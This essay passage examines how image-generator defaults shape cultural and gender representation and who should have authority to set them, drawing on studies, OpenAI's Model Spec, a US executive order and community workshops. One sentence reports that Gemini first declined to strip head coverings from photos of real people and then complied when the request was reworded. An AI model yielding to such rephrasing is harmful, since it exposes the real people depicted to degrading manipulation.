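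The search for studies ended in 2017, before today's image generators existed. Defaults may work differently for pictures than for pensions, because users see a picture at once and can notice a cowherd more easily than a poor investment. But people often make pictures in a hurry, and White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found across four experiments that defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide.

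Defaults are weakest when people have clear preferences. Sunstein points out that the legal default in the United States is for both spouses to keep their names when they marry, but about 80 percent of women change theirs. In a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay, only about a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate after a year. A couple designing their own wedding invitation will probably correct a picture that shows the wrong country, but someone illustrating a slide about event planning may not. A default will therefore have the most influence on pictures whose makers care least about the culture shown.

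### How suggestions and pictures change people's expectations

A default can affect people even when they are free to ignore it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with writing, not pictures. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. They could accept a suggestion by pressing one key or ignore it by continuing to type. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

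Writers accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions, but Indian and American essays still became more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

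Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse. With suggestions, Indian essays were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American essays, while American essays were 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian ones.

The model's suggestions changed how Indian writers described their own festivals more than which festival they chose. Five of the 36 writers with suggestions wrote about Christmas, the festival the model proposed, compared with three of the 24 without. Essays about Diwali written without help often mentioned worship and other rituals, while those written with suggestions tended to be about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An image generator could have a similar effect on someone who asks for a picture of Diwali and accepts a generic party with lamps.

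The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The similarity test treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone wrote differently once the suggestions were gone.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) studied Google image search results, not generated images. They connected through servers in 37 countries, searched for "person" in the main local language and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality, according to an index covering work, education, health and politics, tended to have more men in their results. The pattern appeared again three months later in 52 countries.

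Men made up about 90 percent of the people in results for Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30 percent in Belgium. Inequality accounted for only roughly a quarter of the variation between countries, so the results don't simply mirror local conditions. A company that localized its image generator by copying what the web shows in each place could reproduce these differences.

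Vlasceanu and Amodio tested the effect of exposure by showing 130 Americans supposed image search results for four unfamiliar occupations, including peruker (a wigmaker). Some sets of pictures had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Beforehand, participants tended to think a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, 58 percent of answers favoured a woman among those who saw balanced pictures, compared with 31 percent among those who saw mostly men. Participants were also more likely to choose a woman from two job candidates after seeing balanced pictures. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, pictures of mostly women shifted answers toward women.

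These are large effects from a single viewing, but the researchers deliberately chose jobs that participants knew nothing about. Someone who sees nine male wigmakers and one woman can reasonably guess that most wigmakers are men. Beliefs about doctors or weddings would probably be harder to change. The participants were also all in the United States, so the experiments don't show how people in Turkey respond to the pictures that Turkish users get.

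An experiment with generated pictures of a familiar job found a smaller change. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that 85 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers showed white men. In each of 100 rounds, 100 participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six real faces. They chose the white man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

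Participants may not notice such an influence. In another experiment in the same paper, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with answers from either an accurate or a biased algorithm. Both algorithms changed people's estimates by about the same amount, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If users misjudge the influence of image generators in the same way, the freedom to override a default protects them less than it seems to.

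### Mirroring a country or correcting it

Suppose nine in ten engineers in a country are men. A localized default for the prompt "an engineer" could match that proportion or show as many women as men. The images could show local offices, clothes and faces in either case, so a company can localize those details and decide separately what to do about inequality.

A default that matches the real share of women among engineers could still show no women to most users who make a single grid. If each picture shows one engineer and has a 10 percent chance of showing a woman, a grid of four will contain only men about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). With equal chances, that happens only about 6 percent of the time. A single grid can't show the 10 percent share accurately, because even one woman in four pictures is 25 percent.

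Supporters of correction argue that people may value a local style of roof as part of their culture, whereas a shortage of women engineers may exist because employers and universities have kept women out. If pictures influence whom people expect to see in a job, and perhaps whom they hire, a default that mirrors the shortage could help prolong it.

Sunstein generally favours the default that most informed people would choose, but he makes an exception for married names. A rule that followed Americans' actual choices would change a wife's name to her husband's unless she objected. Sunstein rejects that rule as discriminatory and thinks the courts would almost certainly find it unconstitutional. A private company isn't bound in the same way as a state, but the example shows that what most people do can be a poor basis for a default.

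A company that wants to mirror a country also needs to know the facts. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared the gender balance of 685 occupations in Google Images with American employment statistics. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the statistics, or about 58 and 54 percent men. A generator that copied pictures from the web would therefore exaggerate a real inequality. People who want defaults to mirror the facts and people who want them to show equality should both want to remove the exaggeration, and they disagree only about whether to go further.

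Going further raises an objection about autonomy. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer may not want help with their attitudes. If the company secretly rewrites the prompt to serve its own idea of a better society, it uses the user as a means of spreading that idea. The picture may also fail at its purpose. In a report about discrimination in engineering, a picture of a cheerful office with equal numbers of men and women would hide the problem the report describes.

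Correction can also make pictures less specific. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) made 1,200 pictures from 100 prompts with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and a Stability AI model. A third of the prompts named a nationality, as in "a photo of a French person", and the rest named a job or described a person with an adjective. A language model scored the pictures for stereotypes against a list of criteria. They then had the prompts rewritten to avoid stereotypes and made new pictures.

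The stereotype scores fell by 61 percent for nationalities, 69 percent for jobs and 51 percent for adjectives. The same criteria guided the rewriting and the scoring, so some of that drop was to be expected. The new pictures were often more generic, and the 17 interviewees often found the stereotyped versions closer to what they had imagined.

Opponents of correction can cite this as evidence that users want something else. Supporters can answer that years of stereotyped pictures helped shape what people imagine. That may be true, but a company that used this argument too freely could dismiss any preference it disliked. A picture that matches what someone imagined also may not be the one they would choose to publish. The best evidence would come from telling users how each set of pictures was made and asking which they wanted to use.

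Defenders of correction can also reply that every option influences users. Sunstein calls the people who design such choices "choice architects" and argues that they can't avoid having some effect. A default that mirrors inequality influences people, and so does a menu. In one study that Sunstein describes, more people said they would get a flu shot when they had to answer yes or no than when they could tick a box to agree. The share was highest when the wording of the two answers stressed that saying no meant a health risk and lost money. A question in an image generator about which country a wedding is in could similarly favour whichever answer came first.

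This reply shows that mirroring isn't neutral, but not that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. Users' choices can prove a company wrong if it is trying to predict what they want, but if it is trying to show them what they ought to see, it may take their complaints as evidence that they need more correction. A label such as "Equal numbers of women and men (change)" would help in both cases, because a user writing about discrimination could see the correction and switch it off.

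### Costs to people who didn't make the picture

Correcting a stereotype may not be paternalistic. Sunstein defines paternalism as influencing people's choices for their own good, and a company may add women to pictures of engineers for the benefit of girls who will see them. The user can still object, but the company isn't claiming to know what is best for that user.

The 30-second and 5-second figures cover only the user, but one person might spend five seconds choosing a picture for a brochure that reaches 10,000 people. In the earlier Firefly example, someone asked for the "world's scariest human" and got pictures of mosques. If another user accepted such a picture and posted it, the calculation would count no error, but the picture would harm Muslims who saw it. Asking the user which country to show wouldn't prevent that harm.

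Sunstein's 2012 essay considers effects on third parties, mainly in organ donation and energy. If one default significantly harms others and another avoids that harm, Sunstein prefers the second. If the harm is serious, the rule may need to be compulsory. If people disagree about whether the harm exists or how large it is, a default that prevents it but lets people opt out may be best.

Image generators seem to fit that last case. Experiments show that pictures can change people's expectations, but mostly over minutes. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up occupations or unrelated subjects. Those who searched for pictures of occupations reported stronger associations between jobs and genders than those who read about the jobs or looked up something else. Three days later, the picture searchers still differed from the comparison group on a test of unconscious associations, but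 the researchers call their results on unconscious bias only suggestive. Nobody has shown how much a generator's default changes hiring or attitudes across a country. On Sunstein's reasoning, that uncertainty favours a corrective default that users can easily override, rather than a compulsory correction or a default that repeats the stereotype.

But correction can also harm the people depicted. If a country bars women from becoming judges, a default that shows equal numbers of male and female judges there makes the exclusion harder to see. Women there might reasonably prefer an accurate picture. Letting the user choose doesn't settle the matter, because a user in Ohio who picks how Nigerian homes should look is choosing for Nigerians as well.

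## Who has the authority to set the default

A company that runs an image generator can edit its prompt rewriter to change what millions of people see when they ask for "a wedding". Having the power to set this default doesn't give the company the right to do so, and users can still object.

Governments, the communities shown in the pictures and the users who request them can also claim a say in the default. A party may choose a good default without being entitled to choose it, so their claims have to be compared on something other than the quality of the pictures, and four tests help. A claim is stronger if the people affected have consented and could have refused (consent), if someone has to answer for a bad default (accountability), if people who object can get the default changed without giving up the product (contest), and if the people in the pictures have a say even when they never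 use the generator (standing).

### Rules that a company writes for itself

A company's best argument for setting the default is practical. The company built the system, and the system has to produce some picture before anyone else has expressed a view. The company can strengthen its claim by publishing its rules, so that outsiders can point out when it breaks them.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document about how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's own instructions for particular products come next, followed by those of developers who build on its models, and then those of users. Guidelines come last, and context alone, such as a user's history, can override them. Localization must never override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law.

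OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country may affect its language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts". OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that included the local curriculum. The company updated the Model Spec in August, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to localization, so the rule probably still stands.

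### Whether a wedding is a fact

OpenAI's rule that localization may affect only language and tone works well for text. ChatGPT can explain a law of physics in formal Estonian without changing the law. But localizing a picture of a wedding might replace the church with a courtyard and the white gown with a red sari, which changes the picture's content. Read strictly, the rule would forbid those changes.

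But the picture isn't factually wrong either, because someone who types "a wedding" hasn't asked how people marry. The same OpenAI statement says that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values", which would be hard to do through language and tone alone.

The Model Spec's section on objectivity offers a way out, because it treats factual questions, personal taste, moral questions and creative work differently. For creative work, the assistant should help without imposing an objective point of view. Applied to pictures, these categories might work as follows:

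| Prompt | Closest category | Could the user's location change the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| "A wedding", for an invitation | Creative work | Yes |
| "A lovely wedding dress" | Personal taste | Yes |
| "Show how people marry in Turkey" | Factual question | No, apart from the language of any captions |
| "What a proper marriage looks like" | Moral question | Only if the pictures still cover several views |

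On this reading, a company could localize most unmarked prompts. The hard cases are pictures that nobody requested as facts but that others will take as facts. If a publisher generates 200 pictures of "a wedding" for a schoolbook about world customs, no single picture is false, but pupils could wrongly conclude from the set that nearly everyone marries in a church.

OpenAI's disclosure promises also work better for answers than for defaults. The company says that when the law requires it to leave something out of a ChatGPT response, it will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Suppose a country bans pictures of same-sex couples. A user there who types "a wedding with two brides" should get a notice. But a user who types "a wedding" gets a bride and groom and no notice, even if the law is why the default never includes two brides, because the system hasn't removed anything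 the user asked for. A permanent label describing the default would close this gap.

The Model Spec has other weaknesses as a basis for authority. OpenAI wrote it, interprets it and can change it. Its promises about localization cover OpenAI's own consumer products, and OpenAI only encourages outside developers to follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow the ranking even when some people disagree with the result, so anyone who dislikes a default has to ask the company to change it. OpenAI also gathers public feedback through a process it calls collective alignment, but this doesn't give the public a vote.

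Defenders of companies can reply that a company has a reason to listen to its customers, since dissatisfied ones may switch to a competitor. But people who aren't customers can't apply that pressure. For example, a Nigerian who has never used ChatGPT can't threaten to leave over how it depicts Nigerian homes.

### Governments as customers

Governments can argue that societies use law to settle questions they don't want to leave to companies, and elected governments can add that voters chose them. The clearest example involving generated images is President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025).

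The order criticizes one model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and another for refusing to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements. It doesn't name the models, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies the cases as 2024 incidents involving Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy when users ask for facts, including historical ones. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor that loses its contract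 for breaking these terms must pay for the model's removal.

The truth-seeking principle applies to a prompt like "the Founding Fathers" but hardly to "a wedding". The neutrality principle is more relevant to weddings, and it favours defaults that nobody chose. If a generator's weddings look American only because the weddings in its training data do, nobody has deliberately built in a judgement. Sampling in proportion to population is deliberate, and the order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" among the practices it objects to. A company that corrected a skewed default could therefore face more questions than one that left it alone.

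The company could still comply, because the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by publishing the hidden instructions they give a model. A visible label such as "Countries chosen at random by population (change)" might be enough, and a default that users chose themselves should pass easily. The order also leaves the timing of applying the principles to AI other than language models to later guidance, so it doesn't clearly cover a separate image generator.

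American voters can hold a president responsible for such an order, but people in other countries can't. If a company built one model for everyone and adjusted it to keep its federal contracts, an American purchasing rule would affect the images users in Lagos get when they ask for a wedding.

### Governments as clients and censors

In February 2026, Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricted content.

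OpenAI published its localization statement on the same day. A version that adopted the monarchy's position on disputed facts would seem to break the rule about substance and balance, but that rule is a promise about consumer products, and this version is for the government.

OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country by further training an existing model. Albergotti doesn't report any plans to do this for images, but a company could use similar methods to change the homes, families or streets that an image generator shows by default for that country. A government would have obvious reasons to prefer flattering images.

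It is hard to say who in the UAE could consent to such a default or hold anyone responsible for it. Residents can't vote the ruling families out, and most residents aren't citizens. The chair of G42 is the president's brother and the national security adviser. An investment firm that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The customer, the state and one of the supplier's investors are therefore closely connected.

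Cooperation has continued. On November 2, The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported new agreements after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince. A press release, Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, announces an Arabic model for governments and businesses. Microsoft and G42's Inception42 made the model by further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on selected material, some of it about culture. It is unclear whether the agreements or the model are connected to the version that Albergotti described.

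In September, Ata's *Using AI to create images of public figures?* (2026) reported a warning from the UAE's National Media Authority that AI images of national symbols or public figures require official approval. The authority cited content rules that demand respect for the system of government and national identity. Emarat Al Youm's *"الإمارات للإعلام" يحذر من استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في تمثيل الرموز الوطنية* (2025) had reported much the same warning a year earlier.

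The warning is about people who make such images, not about defaults, but a default could produce such an image without the user asking for it. Firefly users in Finland and the Netherlands reported flags that they hadn't requested. If a localized default added an Emirati flag to "an office" in Dubai, the user might need official approval for it. This possibility is a good reason for a company to know local law before it localizes its defaults.

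### What people in the pictures ask for

People who live in a place know what it looks like and are affected by the impression pictures give of it. In spring 2025, *Back to the Communities* brought together 34 people from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon and Mexico in online workshops to make pictures with Gemini. The prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. Most participants saw this as a problem, but some accepted that a vague prompt needs some default, provided it isn't always Western.

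The participants didn't agree on a replacement. Some wanted a range of cultures to pick from, which resembles a varied global default. Some wanted the system to consider where the user was, which resembles a localized default. Others thought it should say when it didn't know something, for example by telling users that it couldn't draw canjeero, a Somali flatbread, rather than showing chapati or Ethiopian injera. Given this disagreement, a company couldn't settle on a policy just by promising to do what communities want.

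One participant went further and suggested that models should refuse to depict small communities that don't want to be in the training data, which would give those communities a veto. But a Rohingya participant from Myanmar complained of having tried almost every AI platform without getting a picture that looked Rohingya. A rule against depicting small communities would suit people who want to stay out of view but make things worse for people who already feel invisible.

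In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) consulted in more depth with people who know South Asian cultures. They recruited 15 participants for Pakistan, 13 for India and eight for Bangladesh. Each participant joined two 90-minute discussions and suggested prompts in between. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts, ran them through four image models and showed each participant the results for four or five of the prompts. Participants described models failing to recognize cultural subjects, falling back on a dominant culture and repeating clichés.

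They didn't expect every picture to be exactly right. A landmark such as the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore has a correct appearance, while a South Asian family can look many ways. This suggests that communities can't settle every default by expertise alone. Residents can say with authority that a generator has drawn the wrong mosque, but choosing which families appear by default means deciding whom to include.

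The study also shows how much control a company can keep while consulting people. All four researchers worked at Google and made the final choice of prompts and pictures. They therefore call their work "community-centered rather than participatory". The researchers also warn that the participants may mostly reflect richer people in cities, because 17 of the 36 were academic researchers and all had to speak English.

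A project in Montreal let residents' judgements shape an image generator more directly. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organizations over two years to choose six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort, for judging generated pictures of public spaces. Residents compared pairs of pictures, and the researchers used 37,710 comparisons to tune a version of Stable Diffusion. The tuned model's pictures matched local preferences better, although many ratings showed no preference either way.

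Montreal's residents have an unusually strong claim to set the default because they would use the spaces in the pictures. The same method could produce a default for streets in Lagos, but only with judgements from people in Lagos. It also works best when people judge what they would like to see built. A street that everyone prefers may look nothing like an ordinary one, so a default trained on these preferences could mislead people about what streets actually look like.

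### Who speaks for a country

Even if a community has the best claim, somebody has to speak for it, and people from the same country often disagree. In a later part of *Back to the Communities*, eight small groups each rated 39 pictures of their own country. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the raters disagreed, and Dₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. If Dₒ were 0.3 and Dₑ were 0.6, alpha would be 0.5. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Averaged over seven questions, alpha was 0.53 for Pakistan and 0.42 for Ireland, but 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria.

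These figures come from only three or four people per country, and alpha can be low when raters give nearly every picture the same answer. The raters in the Pakistani and Irish groups were also all women of similar ages, so their agreement may be weak evidence about Pakistan or Ireland as a whole.

People from the same country disagreed about some pictures. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning and unsatisfactory, while the two men were satisfied with it and didn't find it demeaning. Irish people living abroad objected more to pictures of people drinking Guinness than those in Ireland did, because they associated the pictures with slights they had experienced as emigrants. A company that consulted only emigrants, who are often easier for it to reach, could choose a different default from one that consulted residents.

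Larger panels are more likely to include members of minorities, but they can still leave out small ones. If a minority makes up 20 percent of a country, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 51 percent chance of including none of its members (0.8³), while a panel of 15 has a 4 percent chance (0.8¹⁵). For a minority of 5 percent, even a panel of 15 would include none of its members 46 percent of the time. Reserving places for minorities would ensure they are included, but they could still lose every vote.

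Companies can also exploit the people they consult. Workshop participants worried that companies would collect cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over its use. They wanted companies to involve communities from the start and to hire cultural experts for development and testing, instead of asking for corrections once a product was finished.

### The user's claim in private and in public

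Users have the simplest claim to set the default, since they asked for the picture. If someone in Leeds makes a picture of a Moroccan house to hang in the kitchen, hardly anyone else has a stake in what the house looks like. The user consents to the choice by making it and can contest a bad picture by asking for another.

The claim is weaker when a picture represents other people in public. In September 2026, the French politician Julien Odoul posted two pictures of a Black Muslim woman crossing a street, with a caption about French liberty. One was a real photograph of her in a hijab and long dress. The other was AI-generated and showed her with bare hair, a tank top and cargo trousers. *AI can strip off hijabs with a prompt, raising safety concerns* also reports that Gemini at first declined to remove head coverings from photos of real people, but did so when told to make the person look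 Western.

That case was much more serious than a default that fills a gap in a prompt, because someone deliberately changed a picture of a real person. But it shows why a user's freedom to choose can't be the only consideration, since the woman in the photograph had no setting to change. People in Lagos are in a similar but milder position when a travel company in Ohio asks for Nigerian homes and prints pictures of shacks, although no single person can say that the picture is of them.

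Some countries hold users responsible for what they publish. According to Mondaq's *Marketing Using AI* (2026), Britain's Advertising Standards Authority holds marketers responsible for any AI output in their advertisements. On September 16 the authority upheld complaints against advertisements for AI image-to-video generators, partly because the advertisements contained harmful gender stereotypes. The same principle applies to other stereotypes, such as those about race or age, according to the article.

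Hidden defaults also seem unfair to users. An advertiser who types "a family" and publishes the result may have to answer for a stereotype that came from the generator's default. If the law holds users responsible, they should be able to see the default and change it. The company that set it should share the responsibility, especially if the generator failed to follow a user's instruction to override it.

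### How the claims compare

| Claimant | Consent | Accountability | Contest | Standing of those depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Users can leave, but people in the pictures can't | To customers, large buyers and courts | Complaints, which it can ignore | Only if the company consults them |
| Elected government | Citizens vote, but foreign users don't | Elections and courts | Lawsuits and campaigns | Its own citizens only |
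| Unelected government | Not required | Weak | Often risky | Depends on the rulers |
| Community panel | Depends on who chose the panel | Weak, since members lose little if they are wrong | Depends on its rules | Strong, except for people it leaves out |
| User | Clear, for the user's own pictures | Strong in advertising, weaker elsewhere | Immediate, if overrides work | None |

Community panels have the strongest standing to decide, but nobody has to answer for their mistakes. Users can contest a bad picture within seconds, but they have no authority to speak for other people. Companies have little consent from the people their defaults affect, but outsiders know whom to blame. No claimant does well on every test, so it makes sense to divide the decision according to what each does best.

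Critics can object that these tests leave out speed and cost. A company can change a default in an afternoon, while a panel might take months, during which users would keep getting the old pictures. This delay is a good reason to let a company make provisional changes, especially to remove an obvious insult, but not to let it make every later decision.

### Dividing the decision

OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority among the company, developers and users. It gives none to the people in the pictures, who can influence the result only through one of those three groups. Adding a role for them would matter whether defaults are global, localized or user-chosen, because in each case the generator may have to depict an ordinary Nigerian wedding, and somebody has to decide what that looks like.

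In a divided system for Turkey, the law could set limits, such as a ban on secretly guessing users' ethnicity and a duty to disclose the default, but it wouldn't choose the dress or the building in a wedding picture. A panel of residents, with reserved places for Kurds and other minorities, would review large batches of pictures, decide which kinds of wedding the default should include and list the clichés to remove. The company would build the default, publish test results and be accountable for failures. The user would see "Weddings in Turkey (change)" and have the final choice for each picture.

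The panel would decide only what people get when they don't ask for something else. If a user in Ohio wanted a picture of a run-down house in Nigeria for a report on housing, a Nigerian panel couldn't forbid it. A community that didn't want to appear could ask the company to draw it only when a user named it. Sacred subjects might justify a stricter rule, but the company should want evidence that the community widely supports one.

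Whoever picks the panel can influence what it approves. The company can choose people who will approve what it has already built, and a panel picked by the government may approve only official views of the country. Drawing residents by lot, as courts draw jurors, would limit both problems. The panel could also publish its reasons and any dissents so that others could challenge them.

Panels need not be very expensive. Qadri and colleagues paid each participant the local equivalent of about $300. At that rate, 15 people in each of the UN's 193 member states would cost roughly $870,000 per round, before translation, staff and recruitment. Even if those raised the total tenfold, a company whose users make billions of pictures a week could probably afford it. A small developer couldn't, but several could share panels and publish the results for others to use.

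The arrangement would be weakest where a government refused to respect its limits. If officials insisted that a panel leave out a minority, the company could drop the localized default in that country and ask users to choose. That would deny the government an official picture of the nation, though it could still commission its own model to produce one.
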